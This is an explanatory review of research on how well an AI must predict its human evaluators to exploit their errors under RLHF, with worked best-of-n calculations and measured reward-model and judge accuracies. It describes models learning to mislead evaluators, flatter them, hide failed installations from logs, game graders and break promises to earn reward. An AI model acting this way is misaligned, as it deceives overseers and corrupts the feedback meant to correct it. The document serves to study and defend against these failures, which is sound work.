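# How accurately an AI must predict its human evaluators in order to exploit them

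## Training on human approval, and what it means to model an evaluator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when people can usually recognise a good output, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary, but nobody can write a formula for one. It became the main method for turning language models into assistants, and human choices still go into current systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

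A system's evaluators are the people who judge its outputs, whether paid annotators or ordinary users. They make mistakes. They overlook errors in long answers and work under time pressure, and many like being told they are right. A system trained on their approval can learn to win approval it does not deserve, either by making wrong answers convincing or by flattering the evaluators. To do that, it must in some way predict what they will approve. The question is whether a rough prediction is enough to exploit their mistakes, or whether the prediction must be nearly perfect.

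### How RLHF works

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method the form that most later work follows. The policy, which is the model being trained to choose outputs, produces some behaviour. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the policy trains to score highly on those predictions. The method uses a reward model because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. In OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 human judgements. These took an evaluator less than an hour, while the policy went through roughly 70 hours of simulated practice.

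An invented example shows the same steps with a language model. A user asks whether Rome or New York is further north, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is "Rome, by about one degree of latitude". Answer B is "New York, as its much colder winters suggest". A is right, but evaluators without a map may well find B more plausible because its reason fits what they know about the weather. Suppose 73% of them pick B.

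The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability:

P(evaluator picks B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73% and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities better match the recorded choices, which in the example puts B about one point ahead. The policy then writes many answers to this and other questions, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, although nobody has checked the latitude of Rome at any stage.

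The formula assumes, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out formally, that each annotator has a private value for each response, that random noise alters these values at the moment of choice, and that the annotator picks the response whose resulting value is higher. Because of the noise, an annotator may pick either of two responses with similar private values. Developers also fit one reward model to the pooled choices of many annotators, so its predictions describe something like the group as a whole rather than any particular annotator.

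### Three quantities and two gaps

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that the word "reward" tends to blur. True quality is what the evaluator should measure, such as whether a program works. Establishing it may take experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. Approval is the verdict people actually give, often in a hurry. Predicted approval is the score from the reward model or another cheap substitute for human evaluators. Answer B has no true quality, 73% of evaluators prefer it to A, and a well-fitted reward model predicts about that figure.

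Evaluator error is the gap between true quality and approval. A policy exploits its evaluators when its approval rises through their errors instead of through better work, whether or not anyone intends it. Prediction error is the gap between approval and predicted approval. A policy that takes advantage of prediction error produces outputs that score well but that people dislike. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model that was rewarded for its ROUGE score, an automatic measure of summary quality, and produced barely readable summaries. They consider such failures less harmful because people who recognise a bad output can reject it. Optimizing against a predictor so hard that real approval falls is usually called overoptimization.

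Reducing the prediction error does not reduce the evaluator error. A reward model with no prediction error would still score B above A, because the evaluators choose B. Every improvement in the predictor makes it reproduce the evaluators' judgments more closely, including their mistakes.

A reward model that predicts human verdicts poorly may still train a policy to exploit people, even though people would see through tricks that rely only on the model's quirks. Wen and colleagues argue that a reward model learns from flawed human verdicts and inherits their flaws, so a trick that works on the model may also work on people. In their experiment, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF. They also point out an obstacle to such exploitation: the policy receives the reward model's scores directly but never sees the verdicts of the people who check its work afterwards, so a trick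 learned from the scores has to carry over to those people.

The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's post of June 2017. A robot tasked with grasping items moved its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let evaluators judge depth. The fix improved the evaluators' view, not the reward model, which had presumably learned correctly that evaluators approve of clips where the hand seems to hold something.

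### What counts as a model of an evaluator

Nothing in the account of the robot hand suggests that the policy represented a camera or a person. It is still natural to say that the system as a whole had a model of its evaluators, so the term needs a definition loose enough to cover such cases. An evaluator model is anything that predicts approval, and it can take three forms.

The easiest to study is the separate reward model, because researchers can show it two outputs and compare its choice with a person's.

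A second form is a tendency in the policy's own weights. Suppose that early in training the policy varies its answers more or less randomly, and some include a confident reason. Because evaluators liked such reasons, the reward model scores these answers higher, and the algorithm raises the probability of whatever produced them. After many rounds the policy habitually gives confident reasons, even when it is wrong. The habit closely fits the evaluators' preferences, but the policy never had to represent an evaluator, a preference, or the fact that it was in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explicitly accept in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal concept of reward.

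Paul Christiano had made much the same point about persuasion in general in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many strategies and keep those that work, or can build a good predictive model of Bob and search it for actions that will move him. Either method suits a goal that is easy to measure over a short time, but trial and error cannot achieve the goal of helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal. More recently, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that training an AI research agent on approval leaves its remaining errors concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They do not measure this effect, but their argument also relies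 on selection alone, so it would hold even for an agent with no model of its reviewers.

The third form is explicit reasoning about the evaluator. Its classic statement is Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagined a very capable model, "Alex", that trains on human feedback across many tasks. Alex would learn from the feedback what raters look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they have. It would know its raters about as well as an English student knows how a professor's politics affect grades, and it would get more reward by using this knowledge than by being straightforwardly honest. Cotra called this "playing the training game". The scenario rests on deliberately simplified assumptions and describes a system far more capable than the models of 2022. It also assumes that the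 model understands its evaluators very well, whereas the robot hand succeeded with almost no such understanding.

Reasoning of this kind has since turned up in real models, mostly about automated graders. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to distinguish it from habit by fine-tuning copies of one model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They should behave alike if the model acts from habit, and differently if it acts on its beliefs about the grader. A late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when taught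 that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when taught the reverse. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's sensitivity to these beliefs seems to have grown during training.

On tests designed to elicit reasoning about graders, the o3 checkpoints wrote down such reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, but judged that this had "only modest behavioral effects". These findings show that the third form exists, but they reveal little about how well a model can work out a person's preferences, because the graders were largely programs and the planted beliefs included what the grader would reward.

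### Measuring the prediction

The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the predictor picks the same output as the evaluator. Random guessing gives 50%. *DualEval* (2026) reports pairwise accuracy for two reward models on several kinds of prompt. It counts only pairs where people had a clear favourite, which probably raises both models' scores. The better model matched the human choice in 71.5% to 87.5% of pairs, depending on the subject, and the weaker one in 57.3% to 70.8%.

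Where evaluators give verdicts on single outputs, researchers often report a correlation instead, which is 0 when the prediction has no linear relation to the verdict and 1 when the two move together perfectly. Wen and colleagues needed a stand-in for people who check computer programs. Evaluators in their pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they used a rule that approves a program if it passes the two easiest tests available. The rule's verdicts correlated with those of real evaluators at 0.59.

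The two-test rule's correlation of 0.59 was close to the 0.63 correlation between the verdicts of two human evaluators, so the rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict would have. The human figure is an agreement ceiling, the accuracy with which one person's verdict predicts another's, and it is usually well below perfect. In the Rome question, for example, if 73% of evaluators pick B, someone who knows everything about how the group chooses can do no better than predict B every time, and will be wrong about 27% of the evaluators.

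Ceilings depend on the task and on how they are computed. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, five designers voted on each pair, and on average 74.1% of them sided with the majority. Two individual designers would agree less often. When a panel splits three to two, for example, 60% of its members are in the majority, but only four of the ten possible pairs of designers agree. For preferences between generated images, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) treats a disagreement rate of about 10% as typical, which would put the ceiling much higher.

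A predictor with 70% pairwise accuracy has covered 40% of the distance from guessing to perfection, which most people would call moderate. But it has covered 83% of the distance from guessing to the designers' 74.1%, so it is nearly as good as a colleague. "Moderately accurate" can therefore describe a predictor with most of its learning still ahead of it or one with hardly anything left to learn, and a claim that exploitation needs "near-perfect" prediction is meaningless without a stated scale. A model can also exceed the human ceiling by predicting the majority, since it need not share a single person's momentary noise, although the designers' dataset comes with a warning that any accuracy above 78% on it is suspect.

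A predictor's accuracy also depends on which outputs it is tested on. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the video game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. As a policy changes, it produces outputs that the early comparisons did not cover, so a good score on ordinary outputs is weak evidence that the predictor will be accurate on the new ones.

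### The question in testable form

How do flattery and approval of wrong outputs increase as the predictor's accuracy rises from chance to the agreement ceiling, if the evaluators, the task and the optimization pressure stay the same? Optimization pressure is how hard training or selection pushes for higher predicted approval.

The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct, is a better measure of exploitation than total approval, because a better predictor also helps the policy find answers that deserve approval. For sycophancy, the equivalent measure is how often the system agrees with a false belief or praises weak work. If both rates stay flat until the predictor's accuracy is close to the ceiling and then climb, exploitation needs near-perfect prediction. If they climb from the first few points above chance, partial prediction is enough. A rate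 could also fall again under high optimization pressure, where a weak predictor leads the policy into outputs that nobody likes.

Whatever scale is used to measure accuracy, how much exploitation a given level of it permits depends on whether the predictor has learned where evaluators are right or where they go wrong. In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, actual correctness correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.49. An answer key is therefore a moderately good predictor of approval, and a policy that trains on it does not exploit the evaluators. A rule that had learned only the evaluators' fondness for confident prose might reach the same 0.49 and produce a very different policy.

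## Theory: how much prediction exploitation requires

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to put optimization pressure on a model's answers. The model writes n answers to one question, a predictor of approval scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change, and n alone sets the amount of pressure. Developers use the method in practice, and it suits theory because its effect has an exact formula.

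### Selection with an imperfect predictor

Suppose that an evaluator accepts an answer if its appeal to them exceeds a threshold, where appeal covers everything that affects the verdict, including mood and inattention. The predictor gives each answer a score that estimates its appeal. Scores and appeal are both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose also that they are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and answers with score s have an average appeal of ρs, with normal scatter around it.

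The predictor's pairwise accuracy then depends only on ρ. For two unrelated answers, the difference in score and the difference in appeal are again jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the predictor picks the right answer when the differences have the same sign. One can picture them as the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the lines. The shadows have opposite signs for a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the arrow's directions, which leaves

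pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of two thirds, or about 67%.

Now let the predictor choose among n answers. The highest of n independent standard normal scores has an expected value E(n), which is 0.56 for n = 2, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. Since average appeal is ρ times the score,

expected appeal of the chosen answer = ρ × E(n)

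With ρ = 0.5 and n = 16, the chosen answer is on average 0.88 standard deviations more appealing than a random one. This is a special case of a formula in *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) that applies to any predictor. The formula takes the average real value of answers at each rank u of the predictor's scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and computes a weighted average over all ranks, with weights n·u^(n−1).

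Suppose that evaluators accept the 30% of wrong answers that appeal to them most. On a bell curve, those are the answers with appeal above 0.52. Suppose also that a model facing a question beyond its ability writes 16 wrong answers and submits the one it predicts will appeal most. With ρ = 0.5, the predictor is right about two pairs in three, and the appeal of the chosen answer averages 0.88 with a standard deviation of about 0.91. Evaluators then accept the chosen answer about 65% of the time, which more than doubles their false positive rate. A perfect predictor fails only when the evaluator would reject all 16 answers, which happens with probability 0.7^16, or 0.3%.

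The same calculation for other predictors gives this table.

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Wrong answers accepted, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 30% |
| 56% | 0.2 | 43% |
| 60% | 0.3 | 50% |
| 67% | 0.5 | 65% |
| 75% | 0.7 | 81% |
| 86% | 0.9 | 95% |
| 100% | 1 | 99.7% |

In the table, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds roughly two percentage points of acceptance up to about 75% accuracy. Beyond that, each extra point adds less, with no apparent threshold anywhere in the range. In this model, most of the harm appears well before prediction is nearly perfect.

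More candidates can make up for a weaker predictor, but it takes many more of them because E(n) grows very slowly. If ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, matching the earlier result takes about 3,000 candidates instead of 16. A predictor with 56% accuracy would need around 200,000. A barely informative predictor therefore does some damage immediately, but it cannot match a good one with any realistic number of candidates, at least while the assumptions hold.

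### Where the assumptions fail

In practice, the 16 candidates are correlated, because answers from one model to one question tend to share an approach and often a mistake. Selection then has less variation to work with. If half of the variation in both score and appeal is common to the whole batch, the gain in average appeal is multiplied by √½, and acceptance in the example reaches about 54% instead of 65%.

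The example also contains only wrong answers. If some of the 16 were right, a predictor of approval would often choose one of those, since evaluators usually approve of right answers too. The calculation therefore applies best to hard questions, where the model rarely produces a right answer. It also assumes that one evaluator checks each answer once, and repeated checks lower the rates.

A more serious problem is that the correlation may not hold under optimization. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines a predictor's correlation with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy, typically the model before training, because developers can measure it there. Best-of-n draws its candidates from that model, but RLHF moves the policy away from it, as happened with Pong.

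When the normality assumption fails, a predictor can be more or less useful for exploitation than its overall accuracy suggests. Selection depends mostly on the predictor's top ranks. With 16 candidates, the winner comes from the top tenth of predicted scores 81% of the time. A predictor that is accurate only in that top tenth can therefore do almost as much damage as one that is accurate throughout. A predictor that is accurate nearly everywhere can still fail if its errors fall in the top tenth.

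### One acceptable output is enough

Exploiting an evaluator requires much less than predicting their verdict on every possible answer. A policy only has to find one wrong answer that the evaluator will accept, and it loses nothing by missing others that would also have worked.

Suppose that one wrong answer in a hundred contains a trick, such as an invented citation, and that evaluators accept 90% of the answers containing it but only 30% of wrong answers overall. Suppose also that the predictor recognises this trick and nothing else. Given one accepted and one rejected wrong answer, it will pick the accepted one 51% of the time, guessing whenever the trick does not separate them. By this usual measure, the predictor is barely better than chance. But a batch of 300 wrong answers has a 95% chance of containing the trick at least once, and a policy that learns to use it in every answer gets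 90% of its wrong answers accepted. The formula for normal variables badly underestimates how useful this predictor is for exploitation, because the predictor is informative only about the few answers it scores highest. This assumes that such a trick exists and that the policy sometimes produces it by chance.

Common biases are also easier to learn than individual verdicts. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers sound confident, and evaluators accept 45% of those and 15% of the rest. Rejection is the likelier verdict either way, so the best strategy for guessing each verdict is to always guess "reject", which is right 70% of the time whether or not the guesser knows about the bias. Yet a policy that always sounds confident raises acceptance of wrong answers from 30% to 45%. About a hundred verdicts on wrong answers would usually be enough to detect the difference in acceptance between confident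 answers and the rest.

Pooling evaluators' choices also helps. Suppose that half of the variation in appeal comes from tastes that all evaluators share, and half from personal taste and passing noise. Two evaluators then have a correlation of 0.5 and agree on 67% of pairs. A predictor that knows the shared tastes perfectly, but nothing about any individual, has a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, with each evaluator and a pairwise accuracy of 75%. In the best-of-16 example, it would get about 82% of wrong answers accepted. A reward model fitted to pooled choices learns mainly these shared tastes.

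### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The selection model takes the 30% error rate as given. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues give one formal account of how such errors arise when evaluators reason sensibly but cannot see everything. Their evaluator sees observations, such as a log file, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. They also assume unlimited comparisons, so the reward model matches the evaluator's choices exactly, and all the harm in their analysis comes from evaluator error.

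The main example is an AI agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Evaluators rate a hidden failure r points lower than a visible one. If the log does not mention CUDA, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent never tried to install it or hid a failed attempt. Suspicion here means the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure.

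With r = 1, a 50% chance that the installation works and a suspicion of 50%, the three options compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers | Real value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors, although the evaluator would prefer the logged installation if they could see what happened. The agent does better by hiding errors unless the evaluator's probability that a silent log conceals a failure exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is 5/6 here. An evaluator who puts that probability at 80% would still train the agent to conceal failures.

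Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: compared with a reference policy, the evaluator overestimates the agent's results by more on average, and the agent looks better. Overjustification is the opposite failure, in which the evaluator underestimates the agent's results by less but the results themselves are worse. Suppose the installation has a 10% chance of success and the suspicion is 90%. Stopping after the drivers is the best choice, worth 1 point, but the evaluator sees a silent log, thinks a cover-up is likely and values it at −4.4. Training then favours a logged attempt worth −2.5, which will probably fail but shows that the agent hid nothing. Their central theorem covers settings where each state always produces the same observation. If the policies RLHF treats as optimal differ from the truly optimal ones, the policy it selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification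 or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not have selected.

The theorem assumes perfect prediction, but the example doesn't require it. To learn to hide errors, the agent only needs a reward model that scores a silent failure above a visible one. The evaluator scores these −2 and −4, so the estimated difference between them could be wrong by almost 2 points without changing the agent's choice.

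A better model of the evaluator can also help prevent exploitation. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs about unseen events, so that it could infer from the evaluator's judgments what they actually wanted. This produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors, because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The algorithm therefore cannot learn from the evaluator's choices how much each version is worth, even with unlimited data. The method also requires knowing what the evaluator believes, which is much harder to learn than which outputs they approve.

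### When preference training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy needs no hidden events. An evaluator can read an answer in full and still prefer it because it agrees with a mistaken belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes this more common. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that do not. For best-of-n selection,

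change in the share of endorsing answers = n × Cov(A, U^(n−1))

where A is 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 otherwise, U is the answer's rank by reward, from 0 to 1, and Cov is the covariance over the original model's answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when endorsing answers are overrepresented near the top of the reward ranking. Training with RLHF has a matching formula, in which an exponential of the reward takes the place of the power of the rank. Under weak optimization, the condition for a given prompt comes down to a comparison of averages: sycophancy increases if answers that endorse the false belief have a higher mean reward than answers that correct it.

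The size of the change also depends on the original model. If that model nearly always corrects the user, it produces few endorsing answers for training to promote, so even a biased reward has little effect at first.

The bias in the reward comes from the annotators. Only comparisons between an endorsing and a correcting answer matter, and Shapira and colleagues summarise them by the average log-odds that annotators choose the endorsing answer. If the reward model can represent the annotators' choices exactly, this average is positive precisely when the reward favours endorsement. The average can be negative even if the endorsing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose annotators choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is obvious. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, and weak optimization reduces sycophancy.

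A further theorem shows that a reward model that fits the annotators imperfectly still favours endorsement if the annotators' bias is large enough relative to the model's average error on these pairs. Suppose that annotators choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, and that the reward model's predicted probabilities all lie between 20% and 80%. The theorem then guarantees that weak optimization will amplify sycophancy if those predictions are off by less than about 6 percentage points on average. With larger errors, sycophancy may or may not rise. Errors on other comparisons do not matter, so high overall accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the condition.

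The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty depends on the average of e^(βr) over endorsing answers divided by the same average over correcting answers, where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization. λ is the natural logarithm of that ratio divided by β, or zero if the logarithm is negative. For example, if the original model endorses the user's false belief 30% of the time and the ratio is 2, uncorrected training raises endorsement to 46%. With β = 1, a penalty of 0.69 brings it back to 30%. Among all policies that do not increase sycophancy, the corrected policy is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

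Using the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false and reliably detecting agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model optimized against a flawed detector may exploit its flaws. They did not train a model with their minimal penalty, but they tested the condition itself on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Endorsing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correcting answers did on the rest. As the theory predicts, increasing n in best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on the first group of prompts and reduced it on the second.

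### When selection finds the predictor's mistakes

The argument that exploitation requires accurate prediction starts from extreme scores. An answer can have a very high predicted score because evaluators would love it or because the predictor greatly overestimated their reaction. Strong selection favors whichever kind is more common among the highest scores.

Suppose the earlier predictor with 67% accuracy also has a rare fault that gives one answer in a thousand a random score above all ordinary scores, regardless of the answer's appeal. Pairwise accuracy falls by less than 0.05 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept changes a great deal.

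| Candidates | Without the glitch | With the glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65% | 65% |
| 100 | 79% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 52% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 30% |

With 5,000 candidates, at least one answer has almost certainly triggered the glitch, and the system returns what is effectively a random wrong answer. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the number of candidates approaches 1/δ. A test on a smaller pool therefore cannot rule out such a fault.

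Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome in the limit of strong optimization depends on how quickly large errors become rare. They write the predictor's score as the sum of the quantity developers want and an error. They call the wanted quantity true utility, but the mathematics also applies if it is actual approval. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline, some policies have an arbitrarily high score but no more approval than the original model. If the score and the error are both light-tailed and the error is independent of approval, stronger optimization increases approval without limit.

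RLHF usually includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the original model's. The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the predictor is reliable, but it offers little protection when the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can behave like the original model almost all the time and very rarely produce an output with an enormous mistaken score. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

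Gui and colleagues describe three outcomes as n grows, when rewards have an upper limit and errors do not depend on the real reward. With normally distributed errors, the chosen output keeps improving towards the best possible. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails decline exponentially, it improves up to a plateau. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average. But even with normally distributed errors, selection can end up worse than a random choice if the predictor is noisiest on the outputs with the least real value, because those outputs then produce the most extreme scores. In one such simulation, selection failed even though the predictor's ranking accuracy was 82.8%. Average accuracy alone therefore does not determine whether exploitation will succeed.

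Limited evidence suggests that real reward models mostly do not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score random text, and used one of them to score text written by a language model as well. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring inputs found no enormous rewards, though it could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts. The theorem that guarantees steady improvement requires errors to be independent of approval as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think that errors are not independent in practice, because other researchers have measured overoptimization in experiments where light-tailed, independent errors should have prevented it.

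Gui and colleagues had 13 learned reward models score 32 candidate answers per prompt on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than average. All six involved programming. The researchers compared scores with correctness rather than human approval, so the reward model could have mispredicted what people would approve, which would be a failure to exploit evaluators, or it could have correctly predicted that people would approve incorrect code, which would be a success.

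Exploitation at moderate pressure does not require near-perfect prediction. In the glitch example, acceptance rises from 30% to about 75% before it falls, and a developer who watches human approval would stop near that peak. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives some formal support for limiting optimisation in this way. It shows that for any positive correlation between predictor and true reward, however low, there is at least one setting in which maximising a suitably penalised score leads to a policy that is optimal by the true reward. If approval takes the place of true reward, even a poor predictor can sometimes lead to the most approved policy, but the proof does not show how common such settings are.

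The usual remedies for overoptimization also do little against evaluator error. An effective KL penalty keeps the policy among outputs for which the predictor predicts human verdicts fairly accurately, but these can include persuasive wrong answers. Collecting fresh human verdicts during training corrects glitches, because evaluators reject the strange outputs, but it does not correct persuasive wrong answers, because evaluators approve them. With these updates, the predictor needs to be accurate only on outputs that the current policy is likely to produce.

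## Measurements of how well AI systems predict human approval

Most recent predictors of human approval identify the preferred response in 65% to 80% of pairs where people picked a winner. On several tasks, two people agree about that often. In the best-of-16 example, accuracy in this range is enough to more than double how often evaluators accept wrong answers.

### Reward models and judge models

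Besides reward models, developers use judge models, which are general language models prompted to choose the better of two answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges such as GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks over 80% of the time, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). *MindTailor* (2026) reports that two people agreed about 81% of the time on the same kind of comparison, excluding ties. By that measure, the best judges already agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

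Most later figures are lower. PPE Preference, a common test for reward models, contains 16,038 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers (*S2J*, 2025). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists scores of 59–64% for older open reward models, 67.7% for GPT-4o as a judge and 79.8% for the best of its own reward models, a figure reported by that model's developers. Only one user normally votes on each pair of answers, so the votes can't be used to estimate a ceiling on accuracy from how often users agree.

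Newer general models don't clearly do better as judges. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each matched the recorded choice in 75% of pairs from an older dataset about helpfulness and 65% of pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Each test had only 40 pairs, so the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Accuracy also varies by subject. The stronger reward model in *DualEval* reached its 87.5% in mathematics but only 73.9% in coding.

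A predictor can reach similar accuracy without representing anything about a person or checking any facts. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive human votes, so a rule that always picked the longer answer would have had 72% pairwise accuracy. The voters weren't necessarily wrong, since longer answers often contain more useful material.

Accuracy falls when evaluators can also call a tie. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of twelve AI judges from 2025 and earlier with human verdicts in seven languages, on criteria such as relevance, truthfulness and safety. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time. A rule that always gave the most common human verdict would have scored 66.0%, mainly because people called a tie in most comparisons of truthfulness and nearly all comparisons of safety. The AI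 judges called ties much less often.

Combining judges helps little because they make many of the same mistakes. Among the five best judges in that study, when one was wrong about a comparison, another was also wrong 69% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, shows the same pattern. Eight judges agreed with each other on roughly 70% of items, but with ties allowed, their majority vote matched the human verdict only 48–50% of the time. A small model the researchers trained on human preferences did better than the vote.

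### Agreement ceilings on the same data

Four studies from 2026 allow a comparison between a predictor and the people it is meant to predict:

- In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a judge model decided whether chatbot responses broke specific rules.
- In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and the researchers trained a model to write grading criteria that would reproduce the experts' choices.
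- In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), participants and a language model picked the more persuasive of two arguments.
- In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), the researchers compared two judge models with experts on the design of user interfaces. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Predictor and people | Two people |
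|---|---|---|
| Rule broken or not | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Better research report | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| More persuasive argument | 72.0% (against the majority) | 56.0% |
| Interface design, GPT-5.4 | kappa 0.48 (against the majority) | kappa 0.72 |
| Interface design, GPT-5.5 | kappa 0.59 (against the majority) | kappa 0.72 |

The AI judge is almost interchangeable with a human judge when the rules are clear. For research reports, the trained model's accuracy is 73% of the way from random guessing to the rate at which experts agree with each other.

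The last three rows need more care because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns against comparing a judge's agreement with a majority directly with agreement between two individuals. GPT-5.5's kappa is 82% of the experts' figure, but this probably overstates how close it comes to them. *STATe-of-Thoughts* includes a fairer test, in which the researchers removed one participant and compared both that person and the language model with everyone else. In 84.1% of comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining participants at least as often as the removed person did. This suggests that a language model can predict a group's judgments of persuasiveness at least as well as most of its members can.

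The 71.4% agreement between experts on research reports isn't a strict upper limit on prediction accuracy either, though the researchers treat it as a practical one. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so a predictor that always named the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time. The 86% figure is partly circular, since each expert's own vote helps form the majority, but a predictor that learns what experts have in common could still exceed 71.4%.

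### Predicting one person

People's inconsistency limits how well anything can predict their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

The 68% agreement between the two sessions gives a rough ceiling on how accurately a predictor can match one person's verdicts. Suppose each participant has a stable preference in every pair, and passing noise sometimes reverses the choice, independently in each session. If the noise is equally strong for every pair, it reverses 20% of choices, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A predictor that knew every stable preference would then match 80% of verdicts. If some pairs are always clear and the others are coin tosses, it would match only 68%.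 The sample is small, but 75% accuracy for a named person could already be close to the maximum possible.

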